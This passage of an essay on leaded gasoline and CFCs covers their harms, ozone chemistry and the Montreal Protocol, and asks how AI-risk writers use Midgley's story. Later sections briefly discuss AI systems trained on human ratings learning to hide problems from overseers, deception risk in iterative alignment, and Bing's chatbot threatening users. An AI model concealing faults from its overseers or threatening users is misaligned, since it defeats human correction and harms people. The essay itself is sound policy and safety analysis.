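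Global estimates vary more. The Global Burden of Disease study attributed about 1.5 million deaths in 2021 to lead, mostly from heart disease and strokes. The World Bank economists Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana estimated 5.5 million deaths for 2019, along with 765 million IQ points lost among children under five. The estimates differ mainly because the Global Burden of Disease study counted only heart disease that lead causes by raising blood pressure, while Larsen and Sánchez-Triana also counted heart disease it causes in other ways.

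Neither figure measures the harm from gasoline. Children today take in lead from battery recycling, cookware, paint and adulterated spices. Older adults still carry lead from the gasoline era in their bones, which slowly release it into the blood, so part of the harm to their hearts today is a delayed effect of Midgley's additive. Measuring that part would require records of lifelong exposure that hardly any country has. In 2011, Peter Tsai and Thomas Hatfield estimated that the phase-out of leaded gasoline was preventing 1.2 million early deaths a year, a figure the United Nations often quotes. They extrapolated largely from American data, so it is best read as a rough guess.

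The most contested claim is that leaded gasoline caused the crime wave of the late twentieth century. Violent crime in the United States rose and fell about twenty years after lead exposure did. The economist Jessica Reyes compared states that phased out lead at different speeds and credited the phase-out with more than half of the fall in violent crime in the 1990s. A causal link is plausible because lead impairs self-control. But many other things changed over those decades, and a study in Dunedin, New Zealand, where rich and poor children had similar lead levels, found only a weak link between a child's blood lead and later offending.

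Anthony Higney, Nick Hanley and Mirko Moro pooled 542 estimates from 24 studies in *The lead-crime hypothesis* (2022). They found publication bias: studies that found large effects were more likely to be published. After correcting for it, they estimated that the decline in lead explained between 7 and 28 per cent of the fall in American homicides. Lead probably increased crime, but claims that it was the main cause go well beyond the evidence.

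### How a stable gas destroys ozone

Most gases that people release soon dissolve in rain or react with other chemicals in the lower air. CFCs do neither because they are chemically inert, which is also why Midgley could safely inhale one. They drift for decades until some reach the stratosphere. There, short-wave ultraviolet light, which ozone blocks from reaching the lower air, breaks them apart and frees their chlorine.

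In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, described in the journal Nature what the chlorine does next:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving a molecule of ordinary oxygen. A free oxygen atom then combines with the one the chlorine took, forming a second molecule of ordinary oxygen and releasing the chlorine to react with more ozone. A single chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound, so a trace gas can thin the ozone layer even though the layer contains far more ozone than chlorine.

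Rowland had asked what would eventually happen to CFCs in the air, starting from a measurement by the British scientist James Lovelock. Lovelock had invented a detector that could find a few molecules of a CFC among a trillion molecules of air. On a voyage towards Antarctica in 1971 and 1972, he found one of the gases everywhere he sampled, at levels implying that the atmosphere held close to all that industry had ever made. He wanted to use it to trace winds, and wrote in 1973 that it posed "no conceivable hazard".

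The manufacturers had also begun to ask what happened to the gas they were selling. In 1972 DuPont invited other producers to discuss the question, and the companies agreed to pay for research. But after Molina and Rowland published, the industry fought regulation. DuPont promised to stop production if credible evidence showed a danger to health, much as Kehoe had promised for TEL in 1925, and trade groups attacked the theory as speculation. The United States still banned most CFC spray cans in 1978.

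For a while the sceptics' case seemed to be getting stronger. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had used better data on the reactions to lower its estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent. By then DuPont had cut back its search for substitutes.

### The ozone hole and the treaty

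In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. They had used a type of ground instrument that dated from the 1920s. An American satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

No model had predicted the ozone hole. Molina and Rowland had correctly warned in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone, but they expected a gradual loss high in the stratosphere. The worst damage instead occurred lower down, over Antarctica, where a hole opened within weeks each spring. In 1986, Susan Solomon and colleagues worked out that ice clouds were responsible. In the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, reactions on cloud particles turn chlorine from its stable compounds into active forms, which rapidly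 destroy ozone when sunlight returns.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while research flights from Chile were still gathering the measurements that settled the cause of the Antarctic ozone loss. At first, the treaty only required countries to halve CFC production by the end of the century. In March 1988, DuPont's chairman was still rejecting calls to stop production completely, but later that month, after an international panel had confirmed ozone losses outside Antarctica, the company announced that it would stop. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 required a full phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 elsewhere.

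### What anyone could have known in 1928

Physicists knew by 1928 that an ozone layer existed and that it absorbed ultraviolet light, but they could not yet explain how it formed. Sydney Chapman published the first theory in 1930. Until Lovelock built his instrument in the late 1950s, nobody could detect CFCs at the levels later found in the open air. Chemists worked out the kind of cycle by which traces of a substance destroy stratospheric ozone between 1950 and 1974. A chemist at GM could have reasoned that a gas which reacts with nothing will accumulate, but predicting that it would lead to skin cancer would have required several discoveries that no one had made.

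Better instruments would not have helped in 1928 either. In *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026) ran a climate model 16 times from slightly different starting points to separate human effects from natural variation. They found that today's satellites, had they existed then, could have detected human damage to ozone from 1957, in the upper stratosphere over the tropics. Carbon tetrachloride, rather than Midgley's CFCs, caused most of this early damage. It was an industrial solvent in wide use before CFCs, and it supplied about 69 per cent of the extra ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in 1950.

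It is fairer to criticize the companies that sold CFCs in the 1950s and 1960s for use in spray cans, which released the gas by design. They could have asked Rowland's question without advanced chemistry, but they didn't raise it until 1972.

### The damage avoided

Because countries acted, most of the harm from CFCs never happened. Harry Slaper and colleagues estimated in 1996 that under the strengthened treaty, ozone loss would raise skin cancer rates by at most about 10 per cent, around the middle of this century. With no limits, rates would have quadrupled by 2100.

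In *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (2009), Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world without limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, with production growing by 3 per cent a year from 1974. In the model, 17 per cent of the world's ozone had gone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. The polar losses lasted all year, and the ultraviolet radiation that burns skin more than doubled in northern summers. The simulation assumes that governments would do nothing for ninety years despite obvious damage, so it is more useful as a measure of the harm the chemicals could do than as a forecast.

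Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, thought the world had also been lucky that industry developed CFCs rather than bromine compounds. By his estimate, bromine destroys ozone almost a hundred times as effectively as chlorine, atom for atom, because it does not stay in stable compounds and needs no ice clouds to release it. If industry had developed bromine compounds instead, he said in his Nobel lecture, there would have been an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, probably before anyone understood why.

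This was not entirely chance, since Midgley avoided bromine because he was looking for a non-toxic gas. Bromine is also heavier and scarcer than chlorine. But ozone played no part in his choice. Manufacturers later sold bromine compounds called halons for fire extinguishers, and the Montreal Protocol limits them too.

### The ozone layer in 2026

The ozone hole still opens every year, and its size depends heavily on the weather. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) reported that the 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of records. Scientists at NASA and the US atmospheric agency NOAA (2026) attribute its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. They calculate that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger with the chlorine and bromine levels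 of 2000.

Ozone is therefore still recovering over the long term. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, it should return to its 1980 level in about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from the 2022 edition of the assessment that WMO produces with the UN Environment Programme, and they may change with the new edition. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) page lists the new edition's executive summary as published and the full report as due at the end of the year.

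One threat to the ozone layer's recovery is a treaty exemption that lets factories use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials for plastics and other products. Negotiators allowed this because they accepted, partly on industry's figures, that only about 0.5 per cent of the chemicals would leak. *A regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery by years* (Winn, 2026) reports that atmospheric measurements now suggest about 3.6 per cent. If leakage continues at that rate, *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) projects that recovery at middle latitudes will come six to eleven years late.

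### How long each warning took to work

| | Leaded gasoline | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | 1922 | 1974 |
| First commercial use | 1923 | about 1930 |
| First lasting US limit | 1973 | 1978 |
| US ban | 1996 (road vehicles) | 1996 (production) |
| Worldwide end | 2021 (road vehicles) | 2010 (production, with small exemptions) |

More than forty years passed before anyone gave a credible warning about CFCs, and the first American limit followed four years later. The warning about leaded gasoline came in 1922, before the first sale, but the limit took another 51 years. The 1922 evidence was arguably thin, and counting from Patterson in 1965 instead cuts the delay to eight years. But that makes the preceding four decades look worse, because Kehoe controlled the research that might have strengthened the early warnings.

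CFCs were also easier to give up than lead. Spray cans worked with other propellants, and a handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs. Refiners had to rebuild plants to make high-octane fuel without lead, and millions of older cars ran on leaded fuel. Those obstacles explain part of the difference in how the two were handled, but not why the Public Health Service never carried out the follow-up study its own committee had asked for in 1926.

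## How do writers on AI use Midgley's story, and does the history support them?

Most writers on AI who bring up Midgley treat leaded gasoline and CFCs as the same kind of error. The title of Steven Johnson's 2023 New York Times essay on him calls both "mistakes". The word fits CFCs, but leaded gasoline less well, because scientists had warned about the lead before GM sold any. The difference matters because writers use Midgley to support three separate claims: that testing cannot reveal some harms, that profit and self-deception override warnings, and that new technology is worth the risk unless we could lose everything.

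### Harms that testing misses

Engineers mostly work by iterative design, which means they build something, see what goes wrong, fix it and repeat. John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that AI is most likely to kill everyone if this process breaks down. He imagines asking a future AI for a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build in a garage. The generator works, and the plans spread around the world before anyone notices that the design can also be used to make a bomb, which nobody had thought to ask about.

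Wentworth calls leaded gasoline "a decent historical analogue". He writes that its problems were "nonobvious" and that a test would have had to run for decades on a large scale. But William Mansfield Clark warned of the danger to the public four months before the first sale, and Midgley admitted that he had no data. In his summary, Wentworth uses the example for a narrower point, that feedback on some problems takes a very long time to arrive. The history supports this point better, because no one in the 1920s knew that amounts of lead too small to cause symptoms would lower children's IQ.

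Even this discovery did not require decades of leaded gasoline. Researchers in the 1920s could have attempted a comparison like Herbert Needleman's, because children were already taking in lead from other sources and psychologists had IQ tests. A study in 1925 might have failed because chemists could not yet measure small amounts of lead reliably. But the people funding research were also not looking for that kind of harm.

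CFCs fit Wentworth's argument better, though he does not mention them. If Midgley's group had run more of the same tests on Freon, they would still have missed the damage, because it happens in the stratosphere. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, is therefore right to class CFCs as an accident and to say that people damaged the ozone layer "unknowingly". It exaggerates when it says that the ozone hole "threatened all life on Earth".

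In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues list both of Midgley's products among things "initially thought safe", alongside asbestos, tobacco and thalidomide. They write that manufacturers used lead widely "until its neurotoxic effects came to light". The claim about lead is wrong, because its effects on the brain were plain from the first poisonings of tetraethyl lead workers.

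Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from their list that companies should release new technology slowly, so that flaws appear before it reaches most people. TEL did spread slowly at first, and the expert committee of 1926 examined people already exposed and asked for more research, much as Hendrycks and colleagues would wish. But the follow-up research never took place, and by the end of the 1930s most American gasoline contained lead. A slow release allows time to find harms, but someone has to look for them. A slow release of CFCs would also have helped in another way, by keeping the amount in the air small until chemists understood the stratosphere.

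One reply to Wentworth is that iterative design can work better in some cases than in others. Some fields get faster and clearer feedback, and researchers can sometimes find a way to test a problem that looks untestable. Max Harms, another alignment researcher, explores how far this might go in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). He imagines an AI about as able as a thousand very clever people, imperfectly trained to accept correction, and asks whether a careful team could improve it step by step. Harms puts the risk of disaster from a sudden jump in ability at 25 per cent, from deception at 50 per cent, and from confusion about the goal at 70 per cent. The chance of escaping all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 per cent. He presents these figures as thinking aloud, and concludes that the method would probably fail but that nobody can know in advance that it must.

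Wentworth answered that when people cannot measure what they care about, they measure something easier and usually misunderstand how the two are connected. Robert Kehoe is a better example of this than anything in the original essay. He looked for visible symptoms, so more data of that kind would never have shown him that children were losing IQ points. Clair Patterson and Needleman corrected him by measuring different things, so iteration did eventually work, but only after leaded gasoline had spread around the world.

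### Warnings that lose to profit

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an AI much more capable than humans would wipe them out. Midgley appears in the parable for their twelfth chapter. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review*, their point about leaded gasoline is that people kept adding lead despite many clear warning signs because there was "no definitive proof". That describes the argument in 1925 well.

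Yudkowsky and Soares also use Midgley to explain how clever people come to do dangerous things. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book, they list him with Isaac Newton, who poisoned himself with mercury, among scientists who "deluded themselves into thinking that something dangerous was safe". They add that Midgley got lead poisoning from the same lead he called safe. Self-delusion is only partly the right explanation. Midgley may have deluded himself about exhaust in the street, but he became ill from handling concentrated compounds. When he washed his hands in TEL for reporters, he was deceiving them more than himself.

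Andrew Miller puts more weight on money in *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I.* (2024), an essay he republished in his newsletter, Changing Lanes, in 2026. In his account, GM suppressed ethanol because it "wouldn't make General Motors any money", and then fell into motivated reasoning about lead. GM did deny having an alternative, and it stood to profit far more from lead. But Miller dismisses the shortage of ethanol too quickly, since the country had far too few distilleries to supply a nationwide blend.

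Miller also writes that Alice Hamilton's concerns "were brushed aside", but the critics had some effect at first. Ethyl suspended sales, and the Surgeon General appointed an expert committee. The critics lost later, when nobody carried out the research the committee had asked for. Miller advises giving people who warn about AI at least as much attention as people who see no risk. Officials in 1925 came close to treating the critics of leaded gasoline that way for several months. They then left the subject to Kehoe for forty years, which did more damage than any failure to listen at the conference.

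Miller's essay draws different advice from two other chemicals, mustard gas and dynamite. Countries outlawed chemical weapons in 1925, eight years after mustard gas reached the Western Front, so he argues that they should start work now on a treaty against dangerous AI. Dynamite gave an advantage to the armies that had it, so he argues that useful AI should be widely available to defenders. To act on this advice, a government would need to know which chemical a particular AI system resembled, and people disagree about that.

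In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) writes of leaded gasoline, CFCs, asbestos and DDT that "Naysayers got little traction at the time", and that these were dangers people "didn't sufficiently understand until too late". The first remark fits lead and the second fits CFCs, which had no naysayers in 1928. Nielsen compares such cases to Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 because its designers had assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in it would not react. The parallel with CFCs is close, since Midgley also relied on a substance being inert, and it reacted under conditions he had not considered. Profit became an obstacle to action on CFCs only after Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their warning, and even then it did not delay the first American limits for long.

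Nielsen better explains what the two products have in common. He argues that companies make things safe when customers notice the danger quickly and can blame the seller. This is why airline deaths per passenger have fallen about 50-fold in fifty years. Companies do much less when harm takes decades to appear or falls on other people. Both were true of Freon, which was safe for Frigidaire's customers and gave the company no commercial reason to ask about the stratosphere.

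*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses CFCs in a similar way, as a case of harm to people who had no part in making or using the product. Its AI example is the carbon emissions of data centres. These emissions harm outsiders, but the harm is not hidden, since scientists have studied carbon emissions for decades.

Leaders of AI companies do not behave much like Midgley in public. GM sold TEL under the name Ethyl, which left out the word "lead", while several heads of AI companies have volunteered that their product might kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this difference. They quote Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, who put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent.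 Yudkowsky and Soares say that bridge engineers, by comparison, aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years.

In 1925 the defenders of leaded gasoline denied that anyone had shown a hazard to the public. An AI executive who puts the risk at 10 per cent or more accepts that there is one, so something other than denial must explain why the work continues. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people in the industry have become used to high risks, are too optimistic about their own plans, and do not quite believe what they say. These are guesses about other people's thoughts, as the two writers partly admit. They give less weight to the simpler explanation that each company expects its rivals to build the technology anyway. GM could hardly have said the same about TEL, since much of its appeal was that GM's patents would keep rivals out.

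### Losses that nobody can recover from

Scott Alexander drew a more hopeful conclusion from similar inventions in 2023 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He thinks a world in which people invent "gasoline and refrigerants and medication", and sometimes get it wrong, is still a good bet, but he makes an exception for technology that could destroy everything.

The reasoning is familiar from gambling. Suppose a bet doubles the stake nine times out of ten and otherwise loses it. A gambler who stakes everything ten times in a row has a 35 per cent chance of having any money left. One who stakes 80 per cent of their money each time, and loses one of the ten bets, finishes with about forty times the starting sum. The second gambler faces the same odds but still has money to bet with after a loss.

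The harms from leaded gasoline and CFCs were survivable. Children who absorbed the lead did not regain the IQ points they lost, but countries could still change course and eventually did. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for an international body that would halt unchecked work on advanced AI, cites both phase-outs as encouraging precedents. They show that governments can eliminate a profitable product worldwide. But in both cases the product had already done serious damage, and manufacturers had something else to sell. American refiners also began removing lead partly because it ruined catalytic converters. The phase-outs don't show that governments would stop a technology before it had hurt anyone, which is what the proposal requires.

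Midgley's career also can't be used to estimate how likely an unrecoverable loss is. People can only look back on disasters they survived, so their history would contain no total losses even if such losses were a serious risk. The nearest thing to evidence is Paul Crutzen's point that bromine compounds would have done far more damage than CFCs, though he was not describing human extinction.

Nielsen places CFCs low on his scale of dangers, calling them "serious, but not civilization-threatening". He worries that advanced AI would help people discover dangerous technologies much faster, while defences would still depend on slow institutions. In an earlier essay, *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) observed that societies ban products such as leaded gasoline but leave the underlying research alone. He had long supported that policy, but was beginning to doubt that it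 could last forever. The policy works as long as people have time to withdraw a product after they find the harm. If a future discovery were cheap, easy to use and devastating, a ban on the product would come too late.

### The warnings that came to nothing

A list of past disasters leaves out the false alarms. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists false alarms instead. He cites a 1964 prediction of an age of famine, when an age of obesity came instead. He also cites writers of the early 1970s who thought the Earth could not support 4 billion people, though it now has 8 billion. Fear of AI, he writes, is the latest in a series of panics that "have proven to be wrong".

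Lewis is right that learning from old warnings requires counting the ones that proved wrong. Even the critics of leaded gasoline were sometimes wrong, as Yandell Henderson was about mania on Fifth Avenue. But Lewis's list is as selective as the one by Hendrycks and colleagues. It leaves out Molina and Rowland, as well as Hamilton, who was right about lead. Neither list is a fair sample, so neither can show how often such warnings come true.

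Counting would be difficult anyway, because a warning that prevents harm can look like a false one. Most of the skin cancers that scientists predicted in the 1970s and 1980s will never occur, because governments phased out CFCs. Someone who compared only the predictions with the outcome would wrongly add the ozone layer to Lewis's list of panics.

### How AI differs from a chemical

TEL and CFCs have no goals and behave the same way whether or not a chemist is measuring them, so once Rowland had asked the right question about CFCs, the gas itself did not obstruct his search for the answer. Wentworth thinks AI may be different. Developers often train AI systems on human ratings, which rewards a system for fixing a problem but also for making the problem harder to see. He compares this to a software company that pays its programmers to reduce the number of error messages. Some fix the errors,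 and others just switch off the messages. In the 1920s, people kept information from the public, as when GM and then Ethyl took control of what the US Bureau of Mines could publish. If Wentworth is right, Midgley's story understates the difficulty with AI, because the product itself could help hide the harm.

AI is in some ways easier to deal with than leaded gasoline or CFCs. Harms points out that developers can run a single copy of a system in isolation, slow it down, and try to make it behave as if nobody were watching. Kehoe could do nothing comparable with a city full of children. A company can also withdraw a model from its own servers in a day, whereas CFCs stay in the air for decades. That advantage disappears if the model leaks, since anyone who has a copy can make more.

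### Who does the research

For forty years the lead industry paid for nearly all the research on its own product. This part of the story bears most directly on AI policy, but these writers hardly use it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) come closest in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, where they argue that companies facing regulation tend to fund biased science and then call for more evidence. Their examples are tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, but not lead.

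Lead would have been a better example for these writers than ozone. CFC makers attacked Molina and Rowland's theory, but independent scientists kept working on it, and some of the doubt was honest. In lead research, Kehoe had almost no independent rivals until Patterson.

Casper and colleagues' main proposal also closely fits the events of 1926. They distinguish rules about what a company may do from rules about how it must work, such as requirements to keep records, report accidents and admit outside inspectors. They argue that weak evidence can be a reason to delay a ban, but that it is a reason to adopt the second kind of rule at once, because those rules produce the missing evidence. In 1926 the government followed its expert committee's advice not to ban leaded gasoline but ignored the committee's request for more research.

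AI research today is less concentrated than lead research was under Kehoe, though it is not independent of the industry either. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which most of the computer science faculty had at some point received money from large technology companies or worked for them. They also complain that companies disclose selectively. The industry can apparently be open about the risk of extinction while saying little about a particular failure. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause.

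Kehoe worked for Ethyl, and the Bureau of Mines needed the company's approval to publish. An outside evaluator of AI systems who needs the developer's permission to publish is in the same position as the Bureau, however honest the work. An evaluator who can publish freely may still depend on the developer for access to the system, and so may have a reason to soften criticism. Casper and colleagues, who do not discuss Kehoe, want the law to require independent assessments, including a report on how much access the assessors had. When they compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, China, the European Union and South Korea had part of such a requirement, and Brazil, Canada, Britain and the United States had none.
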